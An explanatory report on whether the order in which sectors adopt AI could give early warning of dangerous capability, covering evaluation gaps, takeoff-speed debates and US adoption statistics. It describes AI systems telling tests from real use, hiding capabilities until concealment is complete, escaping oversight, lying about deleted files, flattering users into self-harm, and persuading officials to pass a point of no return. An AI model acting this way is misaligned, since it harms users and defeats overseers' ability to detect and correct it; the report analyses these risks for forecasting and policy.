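# Does the order in which sectors adopt AI give early warning of dangerous capability?

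## What would count as an early warning

If programmers and traders use artificial intelligence (AI) in their daily work years before hospitals do, everyone else might learn from them, in time to respond, that AI systems have acquired a dangerous ability. That depends partly on whether the early users' work requires that ability, and partly on how much of the work other people can see.

In economics, adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a technology, and diffusion is the technology's spread through an economy over time. People who study AI risk are interested in early adopters because evidence about the risks arrives slowly. The *2026 International AI Safety Report*, written by a team under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while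 those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. If one sector encountered a dangerous AI capability before the others, its experience could give them evidence before they were harmed.

### What a model can do, what people use it for, and what outsiders learn

A model's publicly known uses often fall short of what it can do. A hospital may use a model only to summarise notes, although the same model could find flaws in the software that runs the hospital's network. A trading firm may use a model to the limit of its abilities without disclosing it.

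Even the heaviest users may miss an ability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is successfully showing it. A model can have a capability for a long time before showing it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did significantly better on some problems when prompted to write out its reasoning step by step. Users could not have reported this ability during those months.

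Evaluation means deliberately testing what a model can or will do. Deployment means putting it to real work, including inside the company that developed it. (California's SB 53 (2025) uses "deploy" more narrowly, only for making a model available to a third party.) Watching programmers or traders use AI could give early warning because evaluations can miss dangerous abilities. The *2026 International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the world. It also found that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier, so testers could fail to detect a dangerous ability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case.

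Users give a model far more varied tasks than any tester would think of, and they do so for real purposes. But they choose tasks that are useful to them, so watching real use may never reveal a dangerous ability.

### Which abilities count as dangerous

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could cause large-scale harm. The California law names hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as the main worries, and each covers something fairly specific:

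- Breaking into networks. The system finds flaws in software, writes code that exploits them, and evades detection once it is inside.
- Help with biological weapons. The system gives someone without the training the kind of assistance that an expert could give. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule this out.
- Acting outside human control. The system might break out of the computers it runs on, exploit gaps in the monitoring, or earn money and rent more computing power with it.

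Other lists are longer. For example, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for AI developers also requires them to assess the potential for harmful manipulation of people.

Definitions of large-scale harm vary. Under the California law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of property damage. Shevlane and colleagues had larger harms in mind, giving tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. The threshold affects what can serve as a warning, because systems reach a lower threshold sooner, which leaves less time for a sign to appear beforehand.

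Ordinary mistakes don't count as early warnings of dangerous capability. A model that misreads a scan may cause a patient's death, but the error shows that the model lacks an ability. Shevlane and colleagues exclude incompetent performance from their scope for much the same reason, since existing accuracy tests already cover it.

### Four conditions

The United Nations' disaster-reduction office, UNDRR, defines an early warning system as one that lets people take timely action before a hazardous event. The system includes knowing the risk, detecting the hazard, telling people, and having them ready to act, and a failure in one part can make the others fail. Similarly, an early warning in this report is a sign that a dangerous capability exists or is near, and the sign must be seen outside the organisation where it arises in time for others to respond. A sector that adopts AI can supply such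 a warning only if it meets four conditions.

A sector's adoption of AI can give early warning only if its ordinary work overlaps with the danger, meaning that both use the same skill. A working smoke alarm won't warn a household about a boiler leaking carbon monoxide, because the gas makes no smoke. The overlap is sometimes very close. The *2026 International AI Safety Report* points out, for example, that AI systems that write working code also help people write malware.

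An early warning requires *precedence*, meaning the sector uses the skill before anyone can do serious harm with it. A sector that adopts AI years before hospitals doesn't meet this condition if attackers get the same model on the same day as the sector.

*Visibility.* People outside the firm must be able to see what the system did. If a restaurant's cook falls ill from a batch of oysters and the owner throws out the rest without telling anyone, other restaurants will go on serving oysters from the same supplier.

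Laws can require some of this to be disclosed, but so far they require little. Under California's SB 53, developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, and the office will not begin publishing its anonymised, aggregated yearly summaries until January 2027. Only developers must report, so a bank or software company that merely uses a model has no duty to do so. Most of the listed incidents also involve harm that has already happened, such as a death or injury after a loss of control. The only one that could give the state early warning is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

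A sign counts as an early warning only if it gives enough lead time, meaning that the time between the sign and the harm is longer than the time needed to respond. The time needed depends on the response. A few weeks might be enough to repair a flaw in a widely used program but would be far too short to pass a law, so the same sign can give engineers enough warning and come too late for legislators.

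### How much silence is worth

Most of the time, most sectors will report nothing alarming. Should that reassure anyone?

People often reason that if something were true, they would have heard about it by now. In the Illinois Times, the philosopher Sanford Goldberg gives one example where this reasoning works and one where it fails. A sports fan who has seen no news of a star player's trade can reasonably conclude that the team has not traded the player. But a friend of Goldberg's used the same reasoning to deny that there had been a large fall in extreme world poverty, when in fact it had happened and received little press coverage.

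Goldberg has also worked out when this reasoning is sound, and *The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) builds on his conditions. A source must reliably cover the matter and have had enough time to find out and report. The listener must have been in a position to notice a report and have heard none. Pedersen and Kallestrup also accept the philosopher Axel Gelfert's requirement that the evidence spread beyond whoever first comes across it. A secretive firm fails this requirement, since its staff may know what their system did without anyone outside finding out.

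Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much this matters. Let C be the hypothesis that a dangerous capability exists and S the event that outsiders see a sign of it. Then

P(C | S) = P(S | C) × P(C) / [P(S | C) × P(C) + P(S | not C) × P(not C)]

and the same formula with "no S" in place of S gives the probability after silence. The numbers that follow are illustrative and describe no real sector. Take a prior probability of 20% that the capability exists, and a false-alarm rate of 10%: one time in ten, outsiders think they see a sign when there is no such capability, perhaps because they believed a vendor's boast. An open sector would show a sign 80% of the time if the capability existed. A secretive one would show a sign 15% of the time.

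In a hypothetical set of 1,000 such situations, the capability exists in 200 and is missing in 800. The open sector shows a true sign in 160 cases and a false one in 80, so 160 of its 240 signs are genuine, or 67%. It shows no sign in the other 760 cases, and the capability exists in only 40 of those, about 5%. The secretive sector shows a true sign in only 30 cases and a false one in 80. It shows no sign in the other 890, and the capability exists in 170 of those.

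| Sector | Chance of a sign if the capability exists | Probability after a sign | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 80% | about 67% | about 5% |
| Secretive | 15% | about 27% | about 19% |

Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that the capability existed, and then heard nothing from the secretive sector, would lower that estimate to about 19%. Elliott Sober, in a 2009 paper on absent evidence, measures the strength of evidence by the likelihood ratio. Here that is the chance of silence if the capability exists divided by the chance of silence if it does not. The ratio is 0.20/0.90, or about 0.22, for the open sector and 0.85/0.90, or about 0.94, for the secretive one. A ratio of 1 would mean that silence had no value as evidence. It would take silence from about 26 independent secretive sectors to provide as much reassurance as silence from one open sector. Real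 sectors are hardly independent, since many of them buy their models from the same few developers.

Silence is not evidence if it is equally likely with or without the capability. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, gives the example of a cabin in the snow. The absence of bear tracks is evidence that no bear has visited, but it stops being evidence once you know that a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks is staying there. Stephens adds that somebody has to have looked, since a person who never checks the snow learns nothing from having seen no tracks. In the numerical example, silence from the secretive sector stops being evidence when its chance of showing a sign when the capability exists falls to 10%, the same as the false-alarm rate. Below that, silence counts slightly in favour of the capability, which is the opposite of what most people would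 assume. If firms talked freely about ordinary results but went quiet when they found something valuable, so that a sign appeared only 5% of the time when the capability existed, silence would raise the probability from 20% to about 21%.

The calculation includes overlap and visibility, through the 80% and the 15%, but not precedence or lead time. A sign therefore raises the probability to 67% whether it comes a year before an attack or the day after.

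### Ability and behaviour

So far the hypothesis has been about what a model can do, but a warning might instead concern how it behaves. A sector may give one kind of warning without the other. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues distinguished a model's dangerous capabilities from its propensity to apply them harmfully. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) defines capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do.

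When a security company uses an AI system to break into its clients' networks, with their permission, to find weak points, each success is evidence that the system is able to break in. Because the client asked for the break-in, it isn't evidence that the system would do so uninvited. If an AI office assistant deletes files it was told to keep and then reports that they are safe, that is a warning about its behaviour, even though doing so takes no dangerous skill.

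*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a real case of this second sort. In April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly failed to detect excessive sycophancy, a tendency to flatter and agree, in its model GPT-4o. The model then affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. Everyday conversation exposed a fault that testing had missed, but it did not show outsiders whether the model could attack a network.

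The two kinds of warning also call for different amounts of evidence. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) starts from a standard model of ability in which the chance of success at a task is σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a is the sharpness of the change from failure to success, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. In this model, more ability never lowers the chance of success. With a propensity, too much can be as bad as too little, so the paper multiplies two such curves, one rising past a lower limit and one falling past an upper limit, and success is likely only between the limits. One of its examples offers a choice between a sure $10, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance has the highest average payoff, at $15. An overcautious system takes the sure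 $10, and a reckless one takes the 1% chance, which is worth $5 on average.

Researchers pushed six families of models toward one extreme or the other on four traits, including risk aversion and a preference for red over blue. A propensity estimated on one set of tasks predicted behaviour on tasks not used in the estimate, and propensity and capability together predicted it better than either did alone. This is some reason to think that behaviour in one sector can be informative about behaviour in another. But the traits were mild and deliberately induced, and the tasks were easy multiple-choice questions. The results fall far short of showing that we could predict whether a system that cuts corners in an office would defy its operators somewhere more important.

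One well-documented feat, such as breaking into a well-defended network, gives outsiders strong evidence that a system has an ability. A single misdeed is much weaker evidence of a tendency, because a tendency depends on how often the system does such things and in what circumstances. To judge that, outsiders would need records of many cases, including those in which nothing went wrong.

Whether a warning about a system's abilities or its tendencies matters more depends on the danger. With hacking and biological weapons, a human attacker can supply the intention, so defenders mostly need to know that the ability exists. Shevlane and colleagues therefore suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves by itself. To act outside human control without anyone's help, a system needs both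 the ability to escape oversight and some tendency to do so. If adoption in a sector revealed only the ability, outsiders would still not know whether the system had the tendency.

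## Will profitable use come before dangerous ability?

If AI systems always became profitable before they became dangerous, some sector would nearly always meet the condition of precedence, because it would be earning money from a skill before anyone could use it to do serious harm. AI researchers have argued for years about whether profit comes first, but mostly for the economy as a whole rather than for individual sectors. They call the subject takeoff speed, or how quickly AI goes from a minor influence on the world to an overwhelming one.

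### The case that the economy changes first

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the best-known case in a 2018 essay. His argument has four premises:

1. Before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse AI would have almost as large an effect on economic growth and military power.
3. People will see powerful AI coming and invest heavily, so someone will build and use the worse version as soon as it pays.
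4. Today's AI is slow to put to work and very powerful AI will be fast, so AI in between will take an intermediate time.

It follows that the economy will change visibly before the most powerful systems exist. Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the essay in a written exchange in September 2021, which quotes Christiano's argument that if a developer could raise some sum to train an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier someone could almost certainly have raised half as much to train an AI able to transform the world but not take it over, and earned six months of enormous profits.

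Christiano also proposed a checkable proxy for the claim: world output will double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At the 3–4% that Christiano gave as the current rate in 2021, doubling takes roughly 18 to 23 years. The four years have to end before the one-year doubling starts. Otherwise the prediction would be trivially true, because any year in which output doubles also completes a four-year interval in which it has doubled.

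Christiano called this a slow takeoff, but it is slow only by comparison. AI Impacts, a research group that checked the proxy against economic history, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definitions, under which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries and a moderate one lasts months or years. Christiano also gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten.

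### Jumps, regulators and concealment

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, largely accepted that every powerful AI has a precursor, but he denied that the precursor must have a comparable effect. For example, chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have, but far less than a tenth of humans' impact. Similarly, no cryptocurrency with nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas was handling a tenth as many transactions a year before it.

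Yudkowsky also used the example of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each generation is k times as large as the last, the number of neutrons is multiplied by kⁿ after n generations. After ten thousand generations, k = 0.999 leaves about 0.00005 of the original number, while k = 1.001 produces about 22,000 times the original. A tiny increase in k can therefore turn a reaction that dies out into one that runs away, and Yudkowsky expected AI that improves AI to cross a similar threshold.

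Christiano answered that if some system could take off in a day, an earlier one could have taken off in a month, and would have done so first. Evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas AI companies work hard to make their systems useful. Astral Codex Ten compares the chimpanzee case to a company that forgets to set up a sales department. When it finally does, its sales leap from almost nothing to millions, but only because nobody had tried to sell anything before.

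Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree partly about whether sudden jumps in ability will come from the work that gets most of the money. Christiano expects jumps in areas where little has been spent. He says computer Go leapt forward when DeepMind, a large laboratory, took over from individual programmers, and that such jumps become rare once an industry has spent trillions. Yudkowsky replied that important inventions often come from outside the main effort, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane did. The chimpanzee example shows that a small change in design can have a huge effect, but it is weak evidence that this will happen in a field where rich companies are already searching for such changes.

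Yudkowsky argues that regulation would delay useful AI but not a catastrophe, so the economic figures could stay normal until very late. The argument would apply even if AI improved smoothly. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and the rest of the delay was bureaucratic. Similarly, a company on the verge of ending the world might be able to build a true self-driving car, but the world would end a few years before regulators would have approved it.

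Carl Shulman didn't accept that regulation would block most of the gains. In a follow-up discussion, *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, the two went through the American economy industry by industry. Manufacturing is worth trillions of dollars, and the law permits robotic factories. Finance is worth over a trillion. Software was worth close to half a trillion, and almost nobody regulates how companies write it. Even in medicine and law, a licensed professional can pass on a machine's advice. Yudkowsky objected that the same optimistic reasoning in early 2020 would have predicted that some country would rush to build vaccine factories ahead of approval. Shulman replied that pharmaceuticals are among the most regulated tenth of sectors, and that past growth already reflects a normal amount of stupidity.

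Shulman's list makes it hard to believe regulation could hold back the whole economy. But Yudkowsky's point still holds for the order in which sectors adopt AI, since rules delay it far more in some sectors than in others. In the 2021 exchange, he said if he had to bet on a big jump in income, he would choose something relatively unregulated, like Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

He also argued that an AI might hide what it can do. A system that could conceal only 95% of what it was doing would expect its operators to catch it, so it would do nothing suspicious until it could conceal everything. Its ability might grow smoothly while its visible behaviour changed all at once. If this is right, a sector could use such a system profitably for years and see no sign of the danger.

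### Growth and loss of control as separate effects

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, makes a more general objection. Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, first posted in December 2020, argues that what matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This could come well before any visible disaster. Faster growth and the point of no return are both effects of AI's abilities, and each may need different abilities and follow them after a different delay. In symbols:

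date growth speeds up = A₁ + D₁

date of no return = A₂ + D₂

Growth and the point of no return each come at date A + D, where A is when the necessary abilities arrive and D is the delay before they take effect. Growth gives a useful warning only if it comes before the point of no return by more than the time needed to respond. Suppose, for illustration, that AI able to speed up growth arrives in 2030 and takes six years to spread, while AI able to cause a point of no return arrives in 2033 and needs one year. The point of no return then comes in 2034 and the growth in 2036, although the useful abilities came first.

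Kokotajlo argues that D₁ might be the longer delay. To speed up the world economy, people have to design products, build factories and displace established firms, while an AI seeking power might only have to persuade officials that its safeguards work and its critics are paranoid. One objection is that there are many more ways to be useful than to cause a catastrophe, so some growth should come first. Kokotajlo replies that faster growth might require AI to automate, say, 30% of human tasks, and that by then it could probably do everything at least one route to disaster requires. He concludes only that nobody should be confident that faster growth will come before the point of no return.

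In one of his scenarios, the superpowers enter a kind of cold war and most of the best AI research is not for sale. The technology could speed up growth, but its owners hoard it. Ordinary firms in every sector keep using weaker systems, so an outsider watching them would learn little about the strongest ones. Hoarding would be expensive for a private developer, because sales pay for the computers that train the next model. A government could better afford it. Partial hoarding is much easier, since a developer can use a model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it.

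In another scenario, a government and a technology company pool the country's large computing centres and build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. At first, only buyers who gain more than $10,000 from an hour of its thought would use it, perhaps a government, an AI developer or a few trading firms. Its price would have to fall 200-fold to match a worker who costs $50 an hour. That would take nearly eight years if the price halved every year, or a little over two if it fell tenfold every year.

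In Kokotajlo's story, this AI neutralises its opponents and passes the point of no return while it is still too expensive to change the economy. Later it gets cheaper and growth rises gradually, so output doubles in four years before it doubles in one. This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, but it gives the world no useful warning. The story's starting assumption has some support from Christiano himself, who said in 2021 that for almost all tasks, AI at first needs a lot of computing to succeed, and needs less as the technology improves.

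Kokotajlo also offers a historical precedent, in which many conquered peoples passed the point of no return long before economic growth accelerated. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. World output was still on roughly its ancient trend and did not begin to accelerate strongly until around 1850.

Kokotajlo rightly warns against relying heavily on the analogy. It shows that a shift in power can come before a rise in world growth, but the conquests relied on ships and guns, while the later growth came from steam engines, so it is poor evidence about delays when a single technology has both uses. The conquests also had large economic effects at the time, as Kokotajlo acknowledges when he recommends a history of how quickly colonialism reshaped the world economy. Someone watching shipping and ports would have noticed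 much that total output did not show. That is a reason to watch particular sectors, and Kokotajlo agrees that the market value of leading AI projects would be a significantly better guide than world output.

### Three possible orders

By late 2025 some researchers were asking which of AI's large effects would come first. *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes three illustrative paths.

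On the "silent intelligence explosion" path, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough lets it improve itself rapidly, and the world suddenly faces superintelligent agents. Early adoption would give almost no warning of this. On the "turbocharged economy" path, AI drives growth in many sectors, and people learn by trial and error to handle autonomous agents before an intelligence explosion begins. This is close to Christiano's picture. On the "epistemics first" path, AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. That could help them notice dangers in other sectors, or mislead them if the AI systems they depend on are manipulative.

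The path affects what people should do now. Forethought suggests that on the silent path they should prepare to automate safety research and perhaps to coordinate a slowdown. On the turbocharged path they should build legal and technical frameworks for AI agents. If epistemics come first, they can plan for more ambitious cooperation than institutions could manage today.

Forethought also claims that people may be able to change the order by investing more in some technologies than in others, or by speeding up adoption in one area and slowing it in another. Since the silent path looks unusually dangerous, they might try to avoid it by bringing forward useful applications that contribute little to superintelligence.

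This is plausible, but Forethought only argues for it and gives no example of anyone deliberately reordering the effects of a technology. Economists have built formal models of gradual adoption, which can show when a delay would be worthwhile but not whether governments could enforce one. Speeding up the useful applications also has a drawback, because if hospitals and schools buy more AI from the leading developers, the developers can spend the money on training stronger models. The policy would work best for applications that run on weaker models, or whose revenue goes to someone else.

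### The record so far

Christiano later made a forecast that people can now check. He guessed general-purpose deep learning systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023 and were on track for $10 billion within two or three years. He also thought the technology of the time could earn $10–100 billion a year without further progress or regulatory change.

Revenue has grown faster than that. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026. Annualised revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a year, so it exceeds what a fast-growing company earned in the past twelve months. You and Bye (2026), writing for the research group Epoch AI, found in *An update on AI’s most important number* that the two companies' combined annualised revenue tripled in 2024, more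 than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026.

Christiano had also proposed a way to use revenue as evidence. Suppose believers in a fast takeoff expect AI's annual revenue before takeoff to peak between $10 million and $10 trillion, with equal probability for each tenfold step. Revenue of $100 billion has passed four of the six steps, so they would have given it a one-in-three chance of getting this far, while believers in a slow takeoff predicted that it would. By Bayes' rule, someone who began with Christiano's one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff should lower it to one in seven.

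But believers in a fast takeoff need not accept that even spread. In 2021 Yudkowsky said he would be only mildly surprised if, ten years later, AI was a big deal without being generally intelligent, and he imagined romantic chatbots as a hundred-billion-dollar industry. Someone who already found that plausible learns little from seeing it happen. AI revenue counts more against people who thought AI would stay commercially trivial until takeoff, which was not quite Yudkowsky's view.

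The growth in world output that Christiano predicted has not begun. Todd finds no large effects on GDP or employment so far, and estimates that 5.7% of work tasks were done with AI's help at the end of 2025. Evidence on productivity is mixed even among programmers. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites an Ars Technica report of a study in which coding agents increased the amount of code written but not the amount of finished software, because people still had to review the code.

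It would be surprising if GDP showed much effect from AI yet. Generative AI is about one-thousandth of the world economy by You and Bye's estimate, and if it tripled every year, it would take about six years to match the economy's present size. They don't consider this a reasonable forecast, but it shows how late AI would start to move the growth figures. The table assumes that AI revenue triples every year, each dollar of it adds a dollar to output, and the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year.

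| Years from now | AI revenue as a share of today's world output | World growth that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 24% | 16% |
| 6 | 73% | 37% |
| 7 | 219% | 78% |
| 8 | 656% | 129% |

For three years an economist could mistake the growth for an ordinary boom. If revenue rises smoothly within each year, the world would narrowly pass Christiano's test, because the four-year doubling would be complete about two months before the first one-year doubling began. So even on a path that counts as slow, the proxy would give almost no lead time, while revenue would give years.

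Revenue is also an imperfect signal. You and Bye point out that it would keep rising for a while if models stopped improving, because more people would adopt them. It could also stall while models improved. As Yudkowsky noted, competition can hold a company's earnings far below the value it produces. The economists Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues*, regard AI as a bubble and estimate that firms need $2.4–3.0 trillion a year in additional AI revenue by 2030 to justify their spending, five to six times what they now earn. If the bubble burst, revenue might fall without any model becoming less capable.

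Christiano has been right that AI would earn large sums before any takeoff, and that revenue would grow by steep but fairly regular multiples rather than jump from nothing. But he greatly underestimated the amounts. In 2021 he suggested that Codex might start below $10 million a year and double annually, which would give at most about $320 million by 2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $65 billion by the end of July, and much of its recent growth came from coding agents, according to You and Bye.

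Yudkowsky has been right so far that GDP would carry on as usual while AI became far more capable, and software was a good sector to pick for a jump in income. He also did better on a forecast about mathematics. Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Experimental models from Google and OpenAI did so in the summer of 2025. But Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) cautions that the result is poor evidence of a sudden jump in ability, because the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve. Yudkowsky was very doubtful that AI would attract trillions in investment and revenue before the end of the world, and that doubt looks less justified given the sums that worry Bernstein and Cummings.

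Kokotajlo's warning about GDP has held up well. AI had no large effect on economic output in 2025, when several developers added safeguards because their tests could not rule out that their models could help with biological weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic were already earning billions, so profitable use did come before that alarm. But to know from this use that biology was a concern, people would have needed to know what customers were using the models to do, not just how much the companies earned.

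## Which sectors adopted AI first, and why

In the United States, AI use is most common in the information sector, which includes software and publishing. Every two weeks the Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In early May 2026, 39.7% of information firms said yes, as did 33.9% of finance and insurance firms and about 14% of retailers (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). The rate for all firms was 19.8%.

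Professional services also ranks near the top. Its adoption rate was about 33% at the end of 2025, slightly ahead of finance at about 30%, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note that draws on the same survey. The sector includes computer services firms as well as lawyers, accountants and engineers, so the Census Bureau counts some programmers under information and others under professional services.

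Ramp, a company that sells corporate cards and expense software, records which of its customers pay for an AI product each month. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that the information sector has led in Ramp's data since 2023, with finance close behind. Manufacturing, retail, health care, construction, and hotels and restaurants follow, in that order. A similar sector leads in Britain, where 58% of information and communication firms used AI in June 2026, according to The Next Web's account of official statistics. The rate in hotels and restaurants was much lower.

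The US rate of AI use had risen to 25.0% by the two weeks ending 1 November 2026, from 17.3% a year earlier, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026), a running copy of the Census figures kept by the consultancy Kent Applied. At that pace, about eight percentage points a year, retail would need more than three years to get from 14% to the information sector's May rate. But that wouldn't give three years' warning of a dangerous capability, because criminals can buy most of the same models as soon as software firms do.

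### Two changes to the question

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". Since then it has asked about use "in any of its business functions" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). According to the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), the national rate of AI use among businesses rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, and the broader question lifted it to about 18%.

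The broader question also changed the gaps between sectors. Allen calculates that it raised measured adoption by 10.6 percentage points (47%) in professional services and 7.5 points (159%) in manufacturing. Those figures imply increases from about 23% to 33% and from about 5% to 12%, respectively. Professional firms were nearly five times as likely as manufacturers to report using AI under the old question, and less than three times as likely under the new one. Many manufacturers apparently use AI for office work but not in production.

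The second change followed a September 2026 executive order on "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Since 19 October, the Census Bureau has asked whether a business uses "Super Intelligence or SI", adding that this was formerly called AI. The bureau also replaced technical examples such as machine learning with business ones such as marketing, coding and pricing.

So far the new name has had no obvious effect on the national rate, which went from 24.6% to 24.2% and then 25.0%. In health care, the rate fell from 27.6% to 24.6%, then rose slightly to 25.3%. The drop may reflect confusion over the question, but two surveys are too few to tell. The health care rate also fell by three points in early February, when the wording stayed the same, and regained them in the next survey.

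### Why the headline rates disagree

Estimates of the share of businesses that use AI range from about a fifth to nine in ten. Allen compares the Census survey with one of workers and one of executives. The investor Nathan Benaich, in *AI adoption in 2026* (2026), compares the Census survey with Ramp's index and a survey by the consultancy McKinsey. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, add a version of the Census rate that weights each firm by its number of employees.

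| What the percentage counts | Period | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| US firms (Census Bureau) | Nov 2025 – Jan 2026 | 18% |
| US firms, weighted by number of employees (Census Bureau) | Nov 2025 – Jan 2026 | 32% |
| US workers who use generative AI at work | Nov 2025 | 41% |
| Businesses in Ramp's data that paid for AI that month | Sept 2026 | 55.9% |
| US workers whose firm uses AI, estimated from executives' answers | Nov 2025 | 78% |
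| Respondents in 97 countries whose organisation regularly uses AI (McKinsey) | May – June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

Part of the difference comes from what each source counts. By Allen's figures, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ only about 27% of the workforce, while firms with at least 250 employees make up under 1% of firms and employ 56%. A count of firms is therefore mostly a count of small businesses, whereas 36% of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. Large firms use AI more, at 40.7% in early October 2026 against 23.3% for firms with one to four employees, according to Willison's chart of the Census data.

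Allen thinks differences in who is sampled and counted are probably the main reason the surveys disagree. These differences seem to explain less than Allen thinks, because when the Census Bureau weights its results by employment, its rate rises from 18% to 32%, still 46 points below the executives' figure.

Much of the remaining gap probably comes from how respondents interpret the questions and who answers them. Allen suggests that Census respondents may still take the question to mean substantial use, and about one in ten say they don't know. Senior executives may feel pressure to report that their firms use AI. Non-response could also matter, since only about 10% of businesses answered the supplementary questions that Bonney and colleagues analysed. If firms that use AI were more or less willing to answer than other firms, the estimated rate would be biased, and weighting by size could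 not correct it.

For early warning, the ranking of sectors matters more than their levels of adoption, and the top of the ranking is well supported. In the survey of workers, 63% of those in finance and 62% of those in professional services used generative AI at work, the highest rates among the five large industries that Allen compares. The lower ranks are less certain, since manufacturing ranks above retail in Ramp's data but appears to rank below it in the Census figures.

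### What firms use AI for

Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau asked supplementary questions about 15 business functions. Among firms that used AI, 52% used it for sales and marketing, 45% for strategy and business development, and 41% for information technology, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Few used it for production, distribution or buying supplies. Most used it for three functions or fewer. Where employees used generative AI, the most common task by far was writing or editing.

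These answers are relevant to overlap, the condition that a sector's ordinary work must use the dangerous skill. An advertising agency that writes slogans with a model doesn't learn whether the model can break into a network. IT work comes closest to that skill, but only about 7% of all firms used AI for it (41% of the 18% that used AI at all). Even for those firms, the survey doesn't distinguish asking a model how to reset a printer from having it search for security flaws.

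### Four reasons to adopt early

Firms have more reason to adopt AI where they expect to earn more from it, and the surveys fit this. Among the service sectors that Allen compares, finance and professional services produce the most per employee and use the most AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, found that more productive and higher-paying firms were more likely to use AI. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of studies of how people use its Claude models, reports a similar pattern. Conversations about the work of the best-paid third of occupations typically used about twice as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as those about the worst-paid third.

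This evidence doesn't prove that high returns cause early adoption. Productive firms may also have better managers or more money to experiment with, which would lead them to try new technology early whether or not it was profitable. The firms also can't have been responding to large gains already made, because 89% of the executives reported no effect on productivity over the past three years. The executives did expect an average gain of 1.4% over the next three years.

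The reasons firms give for not adopting AI are somewhat better evidence about cause. In North Carolina, firms that didn't plan to adopt AI most often said it was "not applicable" to their business, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which uses the Census supplement. The second most common reason was a lack of knowledge about what AI can do, so some of these firms may be wrong about whether it applies to them.

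Access to data helps explain which sectors adopted AI first. A developer needs examples to train a model, and a firm that uses the model has to give it the firm's own records in a usable form. Both are easier in programming, because a great deal of code is public and programmers' work is already text on a computer. Much of what a builder or a nurse does is never written down.

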